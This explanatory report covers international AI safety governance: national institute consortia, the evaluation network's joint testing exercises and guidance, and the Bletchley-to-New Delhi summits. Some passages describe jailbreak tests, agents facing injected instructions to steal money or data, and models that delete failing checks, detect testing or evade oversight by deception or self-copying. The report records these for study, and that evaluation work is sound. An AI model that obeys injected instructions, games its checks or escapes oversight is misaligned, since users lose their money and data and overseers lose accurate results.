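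The Korea AI Safety Institute intended its consortium to work through small projects on specific subjects. The institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* proposes that the consortium give the government information and advice and receive policy direction from it. The consortium would also send its findings to the Network of national institutes. The scheme would give a Korean company a route into international discussions that it would struggle to enter alone.

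NIST decides what its consortium works on. Since the May 2026 reorganisation, the consortium has had six task groups. Four draft testing standards, develop tools for assessing risks, look for gaps in evaluation methods and design templates for documenting models and data. A fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information, so that analysts can rely on language models. The sixth, on chemical and biological security, restarts an earlier consortium group.

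### From a guide to a test kit in Japan

Japan's AI Safety Evaluation Environment is a test kit that developed over about two years from two written guides. One sets out what to look for when evaluating an AI system, and the other explains how to red-team one. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines safety broadly, including fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. In March 2025 it revised both guides, adding examples for systems that handle images or sound as well as text. It also added detailed procedures and sample reports after trying the red-teaming method on a prototype.

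The guides were hard to use because a business had to turn their general advice into specific test questions and datasets, which took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. So the institute did this work itself, and in September 2025 it released the resulting kit for free, including the source code and test data. A hospital or a bank can run the kit unchanged or modify it to suit its own system.

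Companies had an organised chance to comment only after this release. In October the institute formed a task force with about ten companies, which compared the problems in their own AI businesses with what the kit could test. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the results in February 2026. The institute planned to propose specific improvements based on the discussions, starting in the financial year that began in April.

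Consulting in this order meant that companies could not weaken the first version before anyone else saw it, but also that the institute learned rather late where its kit did not fit the way businesses use AI. The institute's account lists the general subjects discussed but does not link any change in the software to a company's comment, so an outsider cannot tell whether the companies asked for harder tests, easier ones or just a better interface.

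### Other products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together organisations that use generative AI and specialist firms that test it. They tested finished applications, such as a customer-service assistant, rather than the underlying models. An application adds a company's own data, instructions and software to a model, and any of these can introduce a fault. According to the timetable in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the foundation recruited participants from February 2025, testing followed in the spring, and a report and public showcase came in May.

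A project like this can move quickly because its participants don't have to agree on a common text. Each user and tester can work separately, and the foundation collects the lessons afterwards. The foundation wanted those lessons to inform future standards, but it also hoped they would help the AI testing market grow and help testing firms plan their products. Some members had an interest in that market. Aicadium, for example, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek, said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that it was committed to developing third-party test laboratories.

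The Korean consortium contributed to a more modest publication, an official Korean edition of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the national institute issued in March 2026 (Korea AI Safety Institute, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). The institute's experts translated the report and added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members. The edition is useful to Korean readers, but it is much less than the institute's director planned in January 2025, when he told Asia Business Daily (*AI Safety Research Director*) that the institute would develop an AI risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others.

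NIST's consortium is working on "zero drafts", which are early but fairly complete texts of possible standards, written with help from interested organisations. The first one in the new programme covers how to establish that an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. NIST then submits the draft to the private bodies that write standards, which put it through their normal process. This could save a standards committee months of initial drafting. It also gives large companies two opportunities to shape the wording, since many of them also have staff on those committees.

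### Speed, secrecy and large firms

The best argument for wide membership is that a model's developer does not know every setting in which people will use it. A manufacturer knows how close its workers stand to a robot arm, and a hospital knows which wrong answers would harm a patient. Tests designed without this knowledge may measure the wrong thing. Members may also be more willing to use a guide they helped write, although neither Japan nor South Korea has published figures on how many companies have adopted its guidance.

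Delay is the best-documented drawback. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many partners have different rules for handling information, and acknowledges that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A shortage of AI specialists and limits on public employees' pay add to the problem. Wide membership is therefore only part of the reason for the delay, and doubling the staff may help more than removing a few partners would.

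In May 2026, FedScoop reported that it was unclear what the American consortium had been doing since its founding, because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. NIST described the research as ongoing in a Federal Register notice that month, but in July it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. It seems likely that much of the work had lapsed, probably more because of the change of administration in January 2025 and the renaming of CAISI than because of any disagreement among the 280 members.

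NIST once promised that the consortium's work would be open and transparent. Under the 2026 contract, members may describe the consortium in public only by using a short passage written by NIST or reposting NIST's announcements. NIST also asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. Some of this is reasonable, since a company might otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement, and the approved passage specifically denies that NIST endorses any product. But the restriction goes well beyond advertising, and a university could not freely say that it thought a task group was moving too slowly or giving way to a large company.

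Evidence that large firms dominate is mostly indirect. Singapore gives some members votes and others none. In Japan, the Ubie manager who introduced the healthcare group also led a working group at the Japan Digital Health Alliance (JaDHA), an industry body. JaDHA (2026) later presented the healthcare guide that the government's group had written. The same people can therefore help to write guidance, promote it and sell products it covers. This overlap could equally reflect expertise, since few people in Japan know both medicine and generative AI. Showing that a company had changed the text in its favour would require the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

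When South Korea's AI safety institute opened, its director described it as a body that would support local companies by reducing risks to their global competitiveness, not as a regulator. He also wanted to make sure that safety rules "do not become obstacles". An institute with that purpose can still test honestly, and foreign customers may well prefer products that have passed its tests. But supporting local companies would conflict with honest testing if a test showed that a leading Korean model was unsafe to export.

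Consortia also have limited influence over the companies whose models matter most. OpenAI signed its own memorandum with the Korean institute on 17 June 2026, covering frontier AI safety and cooperation in high-risk fields (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Anthropic had made a similar agreement with Japan's institute the previous October. In the United States, Anthropic belongs to the NIST consortium, but CAISI tests its models under a separate agreement. Companies have reason to prefer separate agreements because they would not want to discuss an unreleased model in front of competitors. Consortia are therefore better suited to working out how to test AI in a clinic or a factory than to learning what the next frontier model can do.

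The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean institute has a firmer legal basis than its consortium. The OECD notes that the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, while the consortium rests on the 2024 memorandum. The consortium contributed to the March report, but that is weaker evidence of current activity than the institute's October workshop. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation was still operating under IMDA in August. NIST was updating its members' contracts at the end of July, ahead of the planned restart.

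## How do national institutes agree on how to test AI?

Two institutes can test the same model competently and still publish very different scores, because a score depends on choices such as how the tester words a question, how long the model may work on it and how many times it may try. The Network of national institutes tries to align those choices. Its members have published three joint tests since 2024, which were mainly meant to compare their methods. In 2026 they also issued a statement of principles and a guide for evaluators.

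### Why two testers can disagree

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, independent of its other attempts. One tester allows a single attempt per task and finds that the model solves about 20 tasks. Another allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the second tester finds that the same model solves about 89 tasks.

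Both figures are correct. Evaluators call the chance that a single attempt succeeds pass@1, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds pass@10. Pass@10 is more relevant to cyber attacks, where one success may be enough. A company that wants the model to do its bookkeeping would care about pass@1, or even about the chance that all ten attempts succeed, which is roughly one in ten million.

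The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. If the model always solved 20 of them and never solved the other 80, both testers would report 20% regardless of how many attempts they allowed. Real models fall in between, so converting one tester's figure into the other's requires a record of the individual attempts.

### How the Network came about

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The network's ten members are nine countries and the European Union, and China is not a member.

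The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that public trust in AI was vital to its adoption. The American explanation focused more on national interest. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

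The regulatory news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The British and American institutes had also dropped the word from their names earlier in 2025, so a sceptic could see the change as part of a wider retreat from safety as a public aim. The Network's early work partly supports the official explanation, because its first joint test used school mathematics problems and all three exercises put method ahead of results. But the second and third exercises also tested whether models would help with crime or fraud. The 2026 guide leaves out such tests of safeguards, so the sceptic has a point about the guide, whatever the reason for the new name.

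### The pilot of November 2024

| Exercise | Leading institutes | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Several unnamed models | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information in nine languages; cybersecurity |

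For the pilot, the three leading institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and MMMLU measures performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models from each other, but they wanted to practise testing together.

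When three national institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the difference to two settings, which controlled how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about 60% of the errors it first counted came from how it ran the test.

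Debugging could not remove the differences between the institutes' results on SQuAD2.0. They scored answers by F1, a measure that combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it included. The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. None of these methods was a mistake, since the American one comes closer to the model's best performance and the simpler ones may come closer to what an ordinary user gets. Institutes therefore need to agree on what they want to measure before they can agree on a method.

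Only the United States ran the test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model, known as an LLM judge, graded the responses, and people at the institutes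 checked its grades.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The paper does not identify which model got which score. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them.

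The LLM judge was less reliable than the institutes needed. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the difference between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a tester relying on the judge alone could have ranked the languages wrongly.

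Human grading was also difficult because some prompts meant different things in different countries. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about infringing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request would not have been wrong there. Most languages also had few graders, and the reported results come from a single run.

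The United Kingdom led a separate strand that tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity, using the public benchmark Cybench and another that France supplied. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand and found that this saved much of the work of reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

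### Agents in July 2025

Nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested agents, but the United States did not. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. The agents used simulated tools, so they never actually sent a fraudulent email, even when they agreed to.

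*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the two models passed about 46% and 23% of these tasks on average. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. A failure did not always mean that an agent had behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such technical failures.

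An agent could also look safer because it was less capable. Canada's team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Because a single pass rate doesn't show this, the French team recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

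Translation was harder than before because the institutes had to translate software as well as questions. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool stopped working. The exercise used two LLM judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. They generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

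In the cybersecurity strand, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In each task, the agent had ten attempts to solve a security puzzle and find a hidden piece of text. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. They were surprised that most changes made little difference, including rewording the prompt, removing a tool and doubling the amount of text the agent could process. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance, but the report names a different model in its analysis than in its closing summary.

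The number of attempts affected the results. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 39. For more than half of the tasks, a tester who gave the first model one attempt could have recorded a failure where a tester who gave it ten recorded a success.

Mistakes by the testers caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as a file the agent could not reach, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks were still solvable by other routes, but warn that the problems may have made the models look weaker than they were.

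### Who does the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the three reports. Singapore and the United Kingdom led part of every exercise and ran models in all three. The reports do not record Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya's role grew from grading Kiswahili responses in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the grading guide.

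This division of labour is efficient, and Canada's position suggests that money alone does not explain it. The reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did, and Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. But the institutes best able to notice when a judge misread Kiswahili or Farsi had the least control over that judge. An institute that has only graded another's results also has less practice in finding faults like Singapore's in the pilot, which was found because three teams had each run the same test.

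### The principles of February 2026

The Network's next publications were about what the members had learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed after the San Diego meeting:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should adjust the model's settings to the purpose, whether that is to find its best performance or its typical one.
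- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use.
- They should take different languages and cultures into account.

Few researchers would object to any of these, and most of them come from problems the institutes had already run into. Members and companies had not settled five harder questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to prioritize when money and time are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

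By the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, three members had written their own answers to some of these questions. The AI Security Institute summarised their answers. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test. France advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform and to start with light tests. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. These papers give the views of individual institutes, so the questions remain open for the Network as a whole.

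### The guide of July 2026

The Network completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that software or another model can grade. Much of it builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide covers similar topics to the first two parts and adds more specific advice for outside evaluators, especially on capability elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation.

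An evaluator following the guide starts by writing down the reason for the test and the "construct", the ability that the test should measure. The definition should be specific, such as "able to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "good at science", and should state what it excludes. If the ability has several parts, such as recalling facts and doing calculations, the test should measure them separately.

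The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that fits, and reads some of the questions, not just the description, to check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. A model may also have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score may show only that it remembers them. Comparing the model with humans helps show whether a score of, say, 10% is good or bad.

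The next step is to set the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The Network advises evaluators to grade every model by the same criteria but does not require them to use the same prompt for each. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so testers who want to measure the most each model can do should adapt it. This issue was behind the SQuAD2.0 results in the pilot.

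However, an evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the score goes up may end up with one that works only on the questions used to tune it. The guide therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five questions, tries out prompts and settings on about 70 to 80% of the full set, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would not need so many questions for tuning. The evaluator should also record every setting, including how much the model may reason, which company's servers run it and whether its safeguards are on.

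Evaluators begin with small trials and keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, because average scores can hide faults that are obvious in the transcripts. The model may have misread the instructions, looked up the answers online or deleted a check that it was failing. It may also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. The guide acknowledges that nobody can yet measure this reliably when the model does not mention it. The company serving the model may be running a degraded version, so evaluators should compare their early results with published scores and investigate large differences. They should also compare an LLM judge's grades with human grades on a sample of responses.

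The guide leaves out a good deal. It does not cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results, and it sets aside the following kinds of evaluation:

- attempts to get round a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, which raise extra questions about tools and secure test environments
- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
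- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task
- open-world evaluations, a new field

These gaps include many of the most important questions about frontier AI. For example, UK AISI's cyber ranges are agent tests, and testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon requires specialists or a study with human participants. The Network started with automated tests because it thinks new evaluators will probably run those first. It plans further guidance, especially on agents.

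NIST is filling some of the gaps itself. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In a separate report, NIST AI 800-3, it describes a statistical method that it says often estimates uncertainty more precisely, and applies the method to 22 frontier models.

This gives the United States considerable influence over what the Network recommends. NIST said that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that it would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. The guide also draws on British and Singaporean work, and recommends both countries' testing software, Inspect and Moonshot. NIST did ask for public comments on its draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered evidence on how reliably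 agents perform. Civil rights groups praised the effort in a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to expand it. But the Network's guide cites the initial draft, so any later changes to the American text could make the two documents inconsistent.

### What the Network can and cannot do

The Network can help its members find mistakes and understand each other's results. The pilot is the best evidence, since members could have attributed Singapore's low score to the model if two other institutes had not run the same test. Shared methods also save work, because an institute that trusts another's logs and knows its settings does not have to repeat every test. This matters when there is little time before a model's release.

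It cannot make results uniform, and its guide does not try to. For the number of attempts, for example, the guide advises evaluators to choose a method that suits their purpose and say which one they used. Two evaluators could both follow this advice and report 20% and 89%. If both published their settings, readers would at least see why the figures differ. It is too early to know how many evaluators will publish them, because the guide is less than five months old.

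Companies do not need the Network's permission to release models, and members face no penalty for ignoring the guide. Membership also does not guarantee access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from UK AISI, even though both countries belonged to the Network and the United Kingdom was coordinating it.

The members also seem to be doing less testing together. Adan and colleagues searched up to October 2026 and found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. The more urgent work has gone on in smaller groups. In July 2026, the month of the Seoul meeting, UK AISI and CAISI together tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, using agent tests of a kind the Network's guide does not yet cover.

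## What have the international AI summits decided?

The Network, like the Seoul commitments, came out of a series of international summits. Governments have met four times, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each meeting ended with a declaration that has no legal force. The number of countries endorsing the main text roughly tripled between the first summit and the fourth, while its subject shifted from catastrophic risk to access, economic growth and development.

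| Summit | Hosts | Who endorsed the text | What governments said they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Build shared evidence on frontier risks and write national policies to match |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Link their national institutes; propose thresholds for severe risk |
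| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France and India | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Widen access to AI; study its effects on energy and work |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Share voluntary tools and guidance for using AI |

### How a summit works

The summit series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes an improvised arrangement in which the host sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. Officials who organised the earlier summits advised on the paper, and one co-author, Henry de Zoete, now runs UK AISI. These contributors know the procedure first-hand but also have a stake in the series continuing.

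The summits have no set method for choosing a host. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to hold the next one and expected a final decision in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president announced the summit in New Delhi three weeks later.

Officials negotiate a summit's declaration in advance, and European Union papers show that the text can be nearly final days before leaders meet. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states had all voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The next day they received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with only a slight change to the title. For New Delhi, the Council of the European Union's *AI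 Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. It matches the final text except for corrections to the English and a blank space for the number of countries. Leaders could still decide whether to endorse the declaration, but they seem to have left the wording entirely to their officials.

Companies make their promises in separate documents and do not sign the governments' declarations, but they sometimes take part in the same meetings. Eleven private-sector participants, including OpenAI, Meta and Samsung Electronics, joined the leaders' session at Seoul, according to ANKASAM's *World leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*. Before the Paris summit, seven technology companies spent seven months in a working group on AI governance with 29 states, six international organisations and ten civil society groups, according to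 *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

No one is permanently responsible for checking what governments do after each summit. Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core staff that would stay on from one summit to the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 update by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, found that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and the host's choice of agenda.

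### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government wanted its summit to deal with the most advanced models and the worst harm they could do. Ministers from all the invited countries, including the United States and China, attended the first day and signed the declaration. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed on a separate statement on safety testing.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attribute the risks partly to the fact that no one fully understands what these models can do, and call the matter urgent because AI is changing at a rapid and uncertain rate while investment accelerates.

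The Bletchley Declaration uses "affirm" and "recognise" to state beliefs and "resolve" to announce intentions. The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. They only encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

The signatories planned to build shared evidence about the risks and use it to write national policies. But the text allows those policies to differ with each country's circumstances and laws, so governments could agree about the risks without agreeing on how to address them. That probably helps to explain why both the United States and China signed it.

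In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed the launch of UK AISI and a new report on the state of the science among the summit's early practical results. In the weeks before the summit, it had also encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, held in Seoul, made innovation and inclusivity priorities equal to safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Leaders signed a declaration calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", with an annex on scientific cooperation that led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ministers signed a longer statement the next day.

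The ministers were more specific than any summit before or since. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to find the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if nobody took precautions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, which set a deadline but did not commit them to meeting it.

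China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it.

### Paris, February 2025

France made the summit much larger and changed its purpose. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people attended and that President Emmanuel Macron's themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and making AI accessible to all.

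The final statement sets six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and using AI to improve working life (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The second priority lists "safe" among seven qualities that AI should have. The statement also commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it does not mention the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have proposals for by then. The New Delhi declaration does not mention them either.

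The signatories did start some new projects. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, and governments supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The International Energy Agency also announced plans to open an observatory that April to study AI's demand for electricity, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.

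China signed the Paris statement, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't do enough to address harder questions of national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, gave the same explanation in a July letter (*Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, 2025). Downing Street also denied that it was following the American lead (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025).

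Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the Paris declaration. The United Kingdom's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later supports his doubt. That declaration has even less on global governance and does not mention national security, so if those were the government's real objections to the Paris text, they should have applied at least as strongly to the New Delhi text.

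The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, and the Law Gazette thought the two countries had refused for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that American officials had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two, so if the Times was right, the Americans got one of their three conditions, which would fit with their refusal to sign.

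### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first host from the Global South. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes India's approach as focused on inclusion. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, scientific research and energy efficiency.

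Governments typically "take note of" initiatives in the text, including a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that others could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The pillar on security is closest to the earlier summits. In it, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. A country with no testing institute of its own could find the Commons useful, but it includes no tasks for the companies that build frontier models.

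The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Counts of the signatories differ because 88 countries and organisations had signed by 21 February, and three more countries joined within days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Neither South Africa nor Nigeria, which signed at all three earlier summits, is on the embassy's list.

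The New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit, came out a day later than expected. Its wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so the delay probably had little to do with the drafting. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and reported that some people who had hoped for a real change in global governance left with mixed feelings.

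### What the summits gained and lost

The main reason to widen the summits is that frontier models affect the labour markets, elections and computer networks even of countries that build none. Participation did widen, from three African signatories at Bletchley to twelve African countries that had endorsed the New Delhi text by the time the embassy published its list. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a selective group would be accused of letting a few rich countries decide for everyone else. The American and Chinese governments also endorsed the same text at New Delhi, which they had not done at Seoul or Paris.

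But a signature is weak evidence of influence, particularly when the host controls the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* argues that civil society groups need a real exchange with governments and companies, not just seats on panels, and that late decisions about hosts leave these groups reacting to plans already made. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where participants discussed how to pay for wider participation in 2027 and how to hold governments to what they sign, neither of which the summits have settled so far.

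Others think the summits gave up the one job no other forum was doing. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* argues that the broader agenda made the summits overlap with other bodies and made it harder for each summit to build on the last. It recommends that they concentrate on advanced AI and work closely with the national institutes. RUSI, a British defence think tank, complained that the leaked Paris text made only a cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley.

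The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "risk" in some form 18 times, the Paris statement uses it once and the New Delhi declaration never uses it. These counts are crude evidence that the summits moved away from risk, since a government can address a danger without calling it a risk. The disappearance of the threshold proposals is better evidence, because ministers from 27 countries had agreed in writing to develop them.

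It is less clear that wider participation caused the change. The Bletchley Declaration already covered public services, developing countries and the digital divide alongside catastrophic harm, so a summit can discuss both. The host chooses the theme, and according to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, each summit reflected the character of its host. The change of government in Washington also mattered. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and given what Vance said there, even a small meeting on frontier risk would have struggled to get American agreement on thresholds.

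Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part or observing, and a much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The core group would also choose future hosts from its own members. Their list of 16 possible members includes China, which is not in the Network, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Switzerland, the next host, is not on the list either, so it might not have been eligible to host under this scheme. The proposal would probably restore the summits' original focus, but it would also revive the complaint about rich countries and make the problem more permanent.

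### The International AI Safety Report

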